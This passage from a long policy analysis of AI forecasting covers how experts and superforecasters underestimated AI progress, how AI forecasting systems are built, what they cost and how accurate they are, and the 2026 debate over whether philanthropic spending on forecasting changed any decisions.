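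The experts' figure implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. METR had found roughly that rate in its data since 2019, but in the most recent data the horizon doubled closer to every four months. At that faster rate, it would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. Todd forecast 6 hours, which still looked about right in October.

The same survey included a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, given that several forecasts for 2030 had come true or nearly so during those nine months. The median expert saw an 80% chance of human-level AI before 2100, under a demanding definition, and expected it in 2050 if it came.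 The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Forecasts in other surveys have changed much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two editions a year apart.

So far the panel has not identified a group that is reliably better at forecasting AI. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave much the same answers. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute said it still looked forward to finding the panel's most accurate members. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score of at least 60% by 2030, and they now look better than the rest. But when most outcomes arrive earlier than expected, optimists are more accurate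 on nearly every question, whether they understand AI or are simply optimistic. Telling which is the case requires questions on which optimistic forecasts were less accurate, such as the ones about public concern and hydrogen. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate overall than the others.

### Biological weapons

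Forecasts of "uplift", the extra help that AI gives to someone trying to make a weapon, are directly relevant to safeguards. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 did so within months, although most of the experts and superforecasters had expected no model to do it before 2030.

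The experts may have been right that such a model would multiply the risk by five. If so, they were wrong about when the risk would rise. Regular testing can correct that kind of mistake quickly. Without it, a government might have kept planning around a 0.3% risk for years.

AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating, which it did, but this is a less direct measure of accuracy. Under the old framework, the higher rating required a model that helped experts develop a new kind of threat or gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that models would not invent new threats, which seems to have been correct, but they overlooked the second condition. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 met it. But OpenAI first applied the higher rating in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its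 models gave such help, so a forecaster could have judged the models' abilities correctly and still been wrong about the rating.

A forecast of 30% was also good enough for some decisions. Our regulator's threshold is 25%, so the regulator would have bought the safeguard even though the forecasters thought the event probably wouldn't happen.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an August and September 2025 survey in which the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to. The median expert said 60% by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said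 less than 30%.

AI researchers had been more skeptical. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median answer was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. He himself put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

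On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

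Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. An outside forecaster could have judged the ability of existing models correctly and still not have guessed that a company would spend so much on one proof, though people inside OpenAI had a better chance of knowing.

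The wording of a question also matters. For example, a question on whether the Clay Mathematics Institute would award a prize for AI's work by the end of 2026 would probably resolve "no".

### The case that the record is not so bad

Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with AI forecasts. Some events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen, and critics will naturally write about those. Both Todd and Alexander chose some of their examples after a surprise. Finding out whether 5% was unreasonable would require scoring every 5% forecast about AI, including those for events that never happened.

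The failures to predict the four AI results from the 2022 tournament may also amount to fewer than four separate errors, because one improvement in training can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. If the results were strongly linked, that chance could be as high as the probability of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

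Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described extremely fast progress toward superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75%. Todd judges that company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic, but thinks that people who assumed the leaders' dates were up to a year too early would have done well. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

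High benchmark scores may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is unsurprising because company projects are messier than test problems, but a factor of 33 is very large. A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores could therefore have been about right on the length of real tasks AI can do. However, forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is evidence that AI is useful at work because customers pay for useful work. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had $100 billion by July.

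These points make the record look less bad, but they don't explain all of it. Different people answering different questions made forecasts of AI capabilities that were too low in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, so a single surprise in training methods can't explain all the errors. Averaging more forecasts of the same kind wouldn't have corrected these errors, because most were in the same direction.

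The bias seems limited to capabilities and revenue, though. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and agents. He also expected a large increase in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, but neither happened as he had imagined. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies under central direction by mid-2026, but several still compete. If policymakers responded to this record by assuming that everything will happen sooner than forecast, they would probably make such political errors worse.

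### What to buy

The remedy depends on why the forecasts were wrong. If forecasters failed to extend trends, the cheapest remedy, which costs almost nothing, is to print a mechanical trend forecast beside every question and require forecasters to explain any departure from it. Results from the 2022 tournament suggest that the trend forecast would be about as accurate as the median forecast of 169 people.

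Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which one. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and reached 40.7% a year later. Since a score can't exceed 100%, it makes sense to extend the trend in the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. Starting from 24%, the odds slightly more than doubled in 2025, and continuing at that rate gives a score of 55% in September 2026. Starting from 2%, the odds grew by a factor of 34, and continuing at that rate gives 91%. The actual score was 94%. Todd writes that in his early forecasts he often compromised between a slow trend and a newer, faster one, and that the faster one turned out to be right.

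More frequent measurements would help forecasters tell such trends apart, which is a reason to spend on data. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and recommend paying independent evaluators to keep writing new tests and to keep some of them from the companies. Epoch AI wants more data on effects outside the laboratory, because respondents did worst where they had little data to extrapolate from. Collecting data costs more than employing forecasters, but all forecasters can use the results, and so can officials who don't read forecasts.

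The errors might instead come from choosing the wrong people. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on short geopolitical questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* suggests that people learn from such questions to expect slow change, which works well until something changes fast. In 2022 the experts gave the AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, which supports hiring specialists. But the experts' average was still below 25%, and over a thousand AI researchers were off by decades in their forecasts about mathematics. By 2026 the superforecasters on the expert panel expected eight-hour time horizons in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected them. Replacing one group with the other therefore seems unlikely to remove most of the error.

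It might be better to pay forecasters to spend longer on each question. Platforms rarely pay enough for forecasting to be anyone's job, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* notes that forecasting norms favor quick answers to many questions. A few people given a month each to study how reasoning models improve might have noticed the faster trend sooner. No study described here tested this, so a funder should run a small trial that randomly assigns some forecasters more research time.

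Some of the money spent on forecasting should go to question writers, because bad questions limit what forecasts can tell policymakers. Some questions in Metaculus's AI tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 or how much computing a dollar would buy. These have clear answers but no obvious connection to a decision. Other questions use terms that are too vague, such as "human-level" AI, for which the forecaster Misha Yagudin counted at least five definitions. A cluster of related questions, like those written by Good Judgment's successor company, can cover a vague idea, but it takes more work and is duller to read. For biological risk, a useful cluster might include a model's score on a virology test, its effect on novices in a controlled trial, and the company's own rating. A regulator would want to know if these three measures diverged, as they can.

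If a few shared surprises caused most of the forecasting error, the funder needs more questions on different subjects. The formula for forecasters with correlated errors also applies to questions. If the errors on 40 benchmark questions have a correlation of 0.4, the questions provide about as much evidence of forecasters' skill as 2.4 independent questions. Ten questions on subjects such as hacking incidents, chip exports, company revenue and legislation, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much as 5.3 independent questions. If each question costs the same, the ten would cost a quarter as much to write and resolve as the 40.

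## How AI forecasters change the cost

The expert panels and tournaments relied on people to work through every question. AI forecasters now answer similar questions for a few dollars each, and on short-range questions they are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Researchers have tested them much less on the conditional and long-range questions that matter most for policy.

### How an AI forecaster works

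Developers use the word "scaffold" for the program that guides an AI forecaster's language models through a forecast. Suppose the question is whether a publicly available AI model will pass a given hacking test before July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system of Cassi AI, which would handle the question roughly like this:

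1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how close existing models are to passing and which new models companies plan to release. It also writes search queries.
2. The program runs the searches and collects recent pages.
3. It discards pages that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several models read what is left, and each gives a probability with its reasons.
5. Another model compares the reasons and produces the final forecast.

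AI forecasters need search to be accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven analyses by Metaculus, cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score, a measure of error, 3.6 times as large.

The instructions for an AI forecaster can be simple. Metaculus tells its own basic bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It also reminds them that the world changes slowly most of the time. That is good advice on most subjects, but it may make forecasts about AI too low.

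Many developers then correct the final probability using the system's past results. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

new odds = eᵇ × (old odds)ᵃ.

When b is zero, this is the extremizing formula that Good Judgment used in the IARPA tournament. A negative b lowers every forecast, which helps if the system's forecasts tend to be too high. For example, with a = 1.2 and b = −0.3, 70% becomes 67% and 30% becomes 21%. Metaculus found that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. Good Judgment's training course improved individuals' scores by a similar amount.

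### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly tests AI systems on new questions. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still about 0.02 Brier points ahead of the best model in October 2025. The trend at the time suggested that AI would catch up around November 2026.

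By July, AI systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had caught up with the superforecasters, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Cassi's system ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on the platform questions. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure is about 15%, so they may well be a little less accurate than the superforecasters.

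The human scores in this comparison are old. They come from 39 superforecasters who answered the questions once, in July 2024 (Dominus, *The Copier Line*, 2026). The Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its earlier experiments support the objection, since teams did better than individuals. The Institute planned a new human round for fall 2026 but doesn't seem to have published results yet.

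The market prices shown to participants are a bigger concern for a buyer. On the platform questions, ForecastBench shows participants the price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculated that copying this price would score 70.9, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect record scores 100. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

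ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. These models don't search the news, so a good commercial system should score above 51.5 without a price. Most questions a regulator asks have no market price, so a buyer should ask the seller for results on questions of that kind.

Metaculus's FutureEval tournament is a fairer contest because people and bots answer the same new questions and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. Each season a team of ten professional forecasters competes with the ten best bots. The score is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question one point means putting about 1% more probability on what happened, such as 70.7% instead of 70%. The second column below gives the scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the third converts them into probabilities.

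| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Bots' probability for an outcome to which the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the professionals' true lead could be as large as the difference between 70% and 66%, or the bots could lead by about as much.

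Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot. All 274 together scored −12.08, about as badly as the ten best bots had two years earlier. In the spring, the top bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A buyer who wants a second opinion therefore needs only a few good systems.

In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Forecasters on Metaculus had given this a 15% chance during the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Cup is a weaker test than FutureEval because luck matters a lot with only about fifty questions. For example, the bot that came third in the spring was 40th partway through the summer. Also, most contestants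 are amateurs, as a Metaculus engineer pointed out in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

### What a forecast costs

A team of superforecasters takes weeks to answer one question. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the price at tens of thousands of dollars, and in November the blog's author, Scott Alexander, put it at thousands.

A calculation from wages gives a similar range. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week, though he works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. Ten people working a 40-hour week at RAND's $20 to $25 an hour would cost $8,000 to $10,000. If each of them spent only four hours on the question, they would cost $800 to $1,000.

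| Forecaster | Cost per question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Team of superforecasters | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Alexander's estimates |
| Ten people, a week each | $8,000–10,000 | Calculated from RAND's pay |
| Ten people, four hours each | $800–1,000 | Calculated from RAND's pay |
| FutureSearch's AI forecaster | $8 | Seller's price for one forecast |
| GPT-5.5 with research tools | $5.85 | Experiment (*Forecast-Dojo*) |
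| Top 15 winning bots, Metaculus, fall 2025 | About $1.40 | Bot makers' survey answers |

FutureSearch offered Alexander access to write about its product. Its forecast took five minutes and cited 212 sources. The $1.40 covers only running costs, mainly calls to language models. Winning bots made about 28 calls per question, compared with about 7 for the others.

AI forecasts are cheap enough to update often. One of the directors of RAND's forecasting initiative told the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' source that human forecasters would need months for a first round of forecasts because RAND tracks so many topics and regions. Using an AI forecaster to update 100 questions every week for a year would cost about $7,300 at $1.40 per update, or $41,600 at $8.

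For a single big decision, cutting the cost of a forecast from $10,000 to $8 hardly matters. The regulator with the $1 billion safeguard gains $260 million a year from the 70/20 warnings, so even a slight loss of accuracy would outweigh the saving.

Suppose an AI company faces a smaller decision, such as whether to spend $5,000 on extra testing to avoid a possible $20,000 repair. If the prior and the warnings are the same as the regulator's, the warnings are worth $1,300. A team of superforecasters would cost more than that, but an $8 AI forecast would easily pay for itself. Most of the new demand for forecasts should therefore come from decisions too small to justify hiring human forecasters.

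### Conditional and causal questions

AI companies already sell conditional forecasts. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

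Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose dangerous years and calm years are equally common, and a safety law halves the risk of an incident in both.

| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of an incident with the law | Chance of an incident without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Calm year | 20% | 2.5% | 5% |

Legislators mostly pass the law when they can see danger. Incidents therefore happen in 16.5% of the years with the law and only 12% of the years without it, so a correct conditional forecast makes the law look harmful. To find its effect, a forecaster has to compare like with like:

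chance of an incident if legislators impose the law = Σ P(incident | law, z) × P(z),

where z stands for the kind of year. This gives 11.25% with the law and 22.5% without it.

FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* draws the same distinction and directs customers who control the condition to a separate causal tool. People could do the calculation themselves with only two kinds of year, but ten yes-or-no background variables give 1,024 combinations, and each needs one forecast with the law and one without. An AI forecaster could produce all 2,048 forecasts for about $2,900, at $1.40 each. At least one company does something similar, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method can't correct for a variable that everyone forgot to include.

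The Forecasting Research Institute has found a way to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. By doing this many times with and without the change, they can measure its true effect and compare it with the forecast. Real politics is harder to predict than a game with fixed rules, but the test would still be informative if switching to causal questions reduces AI's accuracy by about as much in the game as in real life.

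Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the game as one of the tests in *Is Capability a Liability?* and found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster but may suddenly change course. They note that such quantities are common in finance and epidemiology. AI capabilities and revenue seem to behave similarly, so the newest model may not be the best choice for forecasting them. AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as people have.

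### Distant and unusual events

FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so the results are little evidence of accuracy over long horizons. Alexander asked two commercial systems whether Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same error, and the question won't resolve until 2040.

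The same two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centers. Alexander, whose political allies are campaigning for such a treaty, decided not to rely on these forecasts because the event is so unlike those in the tests. That is a fair reason to doubt them, but it would apply equally to higher forecasts.

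A comparison on political questions is also under way. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch), some on the same events. The forecasts have different dates, so whoever scores them will have to correct for the extra news available to the later ones.

### Why a scaffold loses its value

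In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a basic bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Basic bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from new models. A good scaffold therefore improved forecasts as much as waiting 6 to 12 months for new models, or about nine months on average. By November 2026, Alexander estimated that ordinary models were about six months behind specialized systems.

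Suppose a funder spends $450,000 on a scaffold that stays ahead for nine months, and anyone else can get the same performance by waiting. The funder's lead costs $50,000 a month, or $250 per question at 200 questions a month.

The lead may shrink more slowly than this, because the owner can put a newer model into the same scaffold. Spring 2026 was the first tournament in which none of Metaculus's basic bots reached the top ten, which suggests that scaffolds are becoming more useful. But the owner then has to keep paying to test and repair the scaffold.

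It isn't clear that a large budget would build a better AI forecaster. Among the bot makers Metaculus surveyed in fall 2025, development time had almost no correlation with score (0.08), and some top-ten bots took less than 40 hours to build. An open-source bot came 11th out of 173 in spring 2026. Most funders should pay by the question on short contracts or adapt free software rather than finance their own system.

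### What remains scarce

When forecasts are cheap, most of the cost comes from choosing the questions and establishing their answers. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes to establish each answer, which at $25 an hour would cost about $5.40, almost four times as much as a $1.40 forecast. Someone who knows the decision also has to choose questions whose answers could change it.

AI forecasters make new data more valuable, because one measurement can improve thousands of cheap forecasts. But some of the best data about AI is confidential, and a company may refuse to send unreleased test results to an outside forecasting service. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that an open-weight model adapted by Mantic matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in an experiment. Mantic sells forecasts, and the experiment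 used past questions, so a buyer should repeat it on new ones.

Sellers' claims are often weak because they rely on tests on past questions. The model may have learned the answers in training, or a search may return a page written after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Buyers should ask for scores on forecasts that the seller recorded before the events.

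AI forecasters also make mistakes that a person would spot. Some bots have treated an open question as already settled and given a nearly certain answer. In another case, a bot lost 80 points because of a single mix-up of units. Many winners limit such losses by capping their forecasts, for example at 97%. On Metaculus's scale, raising a forecast from 97% to 99.9% gains about 3 points if the event happens and loses about 340 if it doesn't. Two thirds of the fall 2025 winners also reviewed their bots' work by hand.

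Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that superforecasters should work with AI and do more than catch errors. It quotes Warren Hatch's view that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse and conditions are changing. People also learn from the past, so this argument does not settle whether they should have that larger role.

Good Judgment has some evidence, all of which it produced or summarized itself. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters were certain of an interest rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and an AI system's dipped below 90%. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races and the prediction market scored 0.101 (lower is better). One meeting and 16 races are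 too few to show much, and the Senate comparison didn't include an AI forecaster.

Metaculus's summary cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on the older GPT-4 Turbo improved their forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. The experiment shows that AI can help people forecast, but a buyer with a good AI forecaster needs to know whether people can improve its forecasts.

A buyer can easily test whether human review improves an AI's forecasts by recording each forecast, letting a person study the reasoning for half an hour and change the probability, and later scoring both versions. At $25 an hour, reviewing 100 questions would cost $1,250. If the reviews help, the regulator with the 25% threshold could limit them to forecasts between about 10% and 45%, since a review is unlikely to move the others across the threshold.

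## Checking whether forecasts changed decisions

A forecast that costs $8 and matches the best human forecasters is still wasted if nobody acts on it. In 2026, people who produce and pay for forecasts argued publicly about whether their forecasts had changed anything. The dispute began with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) by Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. He argues that effective altruists, a movement of donors who try to do as much good as possible with their money, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and can point to hardly any decision that it demonstrably improved. By contrast, he writes that donors to other causes can count the hens freed from cages and the lives saved by malaria programs.

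### How much philanthropists spent

Abramovitch says he took his totals from the grant spreadsheets of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The table compares his descriptions with the public grant records of Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures.

| Recipient | Abramovitch's description | Grants in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Tens of millions of dollars | $18.13 million |
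| Metaculus | Millions per year | $11.88 million |
| Sage, which makes forecasting software | Millions | $0.55 million |
| Philip Tetlock, for research | Not mentioned | $0.50 million |
| Good Judgment Inc. | Millions | $0.46 million |
| Automated question writing | Not mentioned | $0.36 million |
| Total | Nearly $100 million, from all donors | $31.9 million |

The institute's share includes $6.3 million from Open Philanthropy for research on forecasting methods, in addition to the $10.1 million in general support. The oldest grant is from March 2016, when Good Ventures recorded $500,000 for Tetlock's work. Abramovitch also wrote that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for clients, had received millions, but he accepted the correction when someone from the Centre replied that it hadn't.

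The table is incomplete. According to a commenter, the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, and the institute's general support accounts for only $10.1 million of that. Another participant mentions an $8 million grant for getting forecasts into government work. Adding that grant and the unexplained $5.8 million brings the total to about $46 million. This is close to one forecasting defender's figure for Coefficient Giving, which is $50 million over nearly a decade.

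Accounting for the rest of Abramovitch's $100 million would require counting money from other donors and from investors in companies such as Manifold, and defining forecasting broadly. One commenter guesses that AI-focused donors spend $10 million a year on forecasting, but reaches that figure only by including projects such as *AI 2027* and METR.

Abramovitch also estimates that the movement has put thousands of person-years into forecasting. At RAND's $20 to $25 an hour, 1,000 person-years would be worth $40 million to $50 million, as much as all of Coefficient Giving's grants. But many of these people forecast for fun and might otherwise have spent the time on another hobby.

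Much of the grant money is also too recent to judge. Grantable, a website that compiles US tax filings, lists the Forecasting Research Institute's expenses as $1.4 million in 2023 and $2.3 million in 2024. If those figures are complete, about $14 million of its $18 million in grants pays for work from 2025 onward.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting in 2015 and made it a separate program in 2023. Early in 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8 million to $10 million for AI systems that help people forecast and reason. On February 25 the funder announced it was winding the program down and would support fewer of the proposals. The forecasting fund closed on March 30, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Abramovitch doesn't expect these grants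 to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. EA Funds, another grantmaker, has included forecasting in the scope of its new AI fund.

The closure mainly changes which projects forecasting proposals compete with for funding. According to Open Philanthropy, the AI budget had already paid for the institute's expert panel and $532,400 worth of Metaculus tournaments between people and language models before the closure. To win money from an AI fund, a forecasting project has to look better than a safety experiment or a new test of dangerous capabilities, and a buyer should be making that comparison anyway.

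Abramovitch accepts that a funder may back many long shots for the sake of one big success, but he thinks it should stop when no success appears. How long to wait depends on how rare successes are. Suppose a worthwhile program has a 5% chance each year of improving one enormously important decision. It would have an 86% chance of achieving nothing in its first three years and a 60% chance of achieving nothing in ten. A lack of visible successes is therefore weak evidence that forecasting has failed. But a funder could use the same arithmetic to excuse a useless program for decades, so it needs to measure something that happens more often. A good candidate is uptake, the chance that a decision-maker acts on a forecast that should change the decision.

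### The institute's evidence of influence

In a reply to Abramovitch, Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on how to respond as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at US and UK agencies. Most of the details are confidential. Outsiders can read the institute's published studies on these subjects but can't find out what a company or agency planned to do before it saw the forecasts.

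Payment would be better evidence than a meeting, because a client who pays probably expects to use the forecast. Another participant believes that AI companies pay the institute for forecasts to use in safety planning, and the Swift Centre says it earns most of its income from clients. But some clients may want an outside report to support a decision they have already made, so payment is better evidence of demand than of influence.

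Rosenberg says the institute has described confidential cases to its funders, who assessed their value. Funders know more than the public, but they have an incentive to believe that their grants worked. An independent reviewer who agreed to keep the details secret could read the files on these cases and publish only how many clients had recorded a plan beforehand, how many forecasts favored a different plan, and how many clients switched.

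Rosenberg's best public example of forecasts influencing a decision is a call for better AI benchmarks, which Open Philanthropy launched partly because of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants had predicted that AI would soon do so well on most existing benchmarks that the tests would stop being informative. They had also shown that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg says the funder told the institute about the tournament's role, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

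An outsider can check the citation, but not whether Open Philanthropy would have launched the call anyway. Forecasters in that tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this hardly affected the decision, because even their slower forecasts gave good reason to start writing harder tests. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $100,000 toward its test of AI forecasters through a call for benchmarks of AI agents, which may be the same call.

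Citations are the easiest evidence to check. Rosenberg lists citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, reports by RAND and major newspapers. These show that people preparing advice for governments found the work worth mentioning, but not that a minister read the passage or changed a plan because of it. The institute has set targets for prominent citations, which is understandable because so much other evidence is secret, but an organization can be cited for striking numbers that no decision depends on.

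Rosenberg thinks the fair comparison is with organizations such as Epoch AI and Our World in Data, which also provide small benefits to many users. That comparison seems right for the institute's public surveys, but it doesn't establish that the surveys are worth their cost. He says that most evaluations of such organizations have disappointed him too.

He also says he is uncertain whether research in his own field, forecasting, will have enough impact. He has been underwhelmed by experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress, and the institute hasn't yet identified whose AI forecasts to trust. It has also struggled to tailor conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs.

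A case from outside the institute is easier to assess. A grantmaker in the discussion argues that research for Open Philanthropy on the difficulty of growing meat in factories probably moved millions of dollars toward better uses, such as campaigns against caging hens. Another commenter doubts that the research moved opinion in the right direction. Even if both are right about the facts they know best, the research may have changed decisions without improving them.

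The other case comes from Eva Vivalt, an economist who helps run a platform for forecasting the results of social science experiments. She uses such forecasts to choose how many people to include in a trial. A researcher who expects an effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 785 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. If forecasters convince the researcher to expect 0.3, the number drops to about 350. The forecast goes into the formula that sets the sample size, so its use is nearly automatic and anyone can calculate how many fewer participants are needed. If the forecast is too high, the trial will have too few participants to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

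### Platforms, talent and access to government

Supporters of Metaculus and Manifold compare them to Wikipedia, arguing that funding a site anyone can use does more good than hiring people to write one forecast at a time. They say tens of thousands of people get information from the two platforms every day. If 20,000 of those people visit Metaculus each day, its $2.75 million grant for 2024 comes to 38 cents per visit. That is cheap, but few visitors are about to make an important decision.

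People with a decision to make may not get much help either. One commenter had posted questions on Metaculus because he wanted the answers, but too few people forecast on them to change his mind often. He would now do better to pay for an AI forecast. The platforms' records of resolved questions are still useful for testing AI forecasters. The Swift Centre's representative thinks a few hundred thousand dollars would be enough to maintain core platforms such as Metaculus.

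Abramovitch suggested asking three smart people instead. Vivalt replied that this is also forecasting, and that research on forecasting can improve it. In her data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments brought the total reduction to 84%. Most of her forecasters knew the field, so three smart people who don't might not do as well.

Forecasting contests may also help employers find talent. Former top forecasters have gone on to run well-known studies at METR and to help write *AI 2027*, and one lawyer says they could not have worked with Epoch AI without a strong record on Metaculus. Abramovitch asks whether the contests gave such people opportunities or whether able people do well at both forecasting and research. A funder could investigate by comparing the later careers of forecasters who barely made a tournament's top group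 with those who barely missed it. The two groups would have nearly the same ability, so a large difference would suggest that making the top group helped their careers.

A forecasting contest may be a cheap way to recruit. Good Judgment's first-year payments came to about $5,600 per superforecaster. This gives employers a reason to sponsor contests, as the hedge fund Bridgewater has done on Metaculus. It is a weaker reason to spend money meant to improve AI policy, unless the people recruited go on to work on AI policy.

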